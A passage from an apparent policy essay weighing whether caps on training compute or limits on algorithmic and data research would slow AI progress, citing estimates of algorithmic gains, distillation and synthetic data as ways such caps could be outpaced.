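Tillman's rate may be too fast for this purpose, because nearly all of it comes from the switch to the Transformer, which can't happen again. But 10^24 FLOP is a million times the compute that rate is based on. A cap at this level would still allow developers to use any scale-dependent method that works at compute well below the cap, including ones nobody has discovered yet.

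Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could also slow discovery, since a method that is valuable at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. They expect developers with large compute budgets to benefit most from scale-dependent methods. A cap would therefore reduce large companies' advantage over small ones.

If the data explanation is right, a cap would be less effective, because developers could keep improving their training text without exceeding it. At Patel and Han's rate for data alone, the 100-fold reduction would take about 11 years. Distillation could shorten this considerably, because a cap on new training runs would still let developers use larger existing models as teachers or to write synthetic data. To prevent this, regulators would have to restrict access to those models and monitor work on datasets, a much broader task than monitoring large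 training runs. Sanderson and colleagues also warn that hardware controls wouldn't stop progress from methods that work at any scale, since their experiments found gains in very small models.

Another kind of proposal would let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought cites a plan called AI 2040, in which the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Tillman doubts that this can work if gains depend on scale, because more compute makes good algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it. Restrictions on data research might hold up better in one respect, since filtering seems to matter less as compute grows. But developers could also use the extra compute to generate synthetic data, so they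 would depend less on human-written text, which such restrictions could most easily control.
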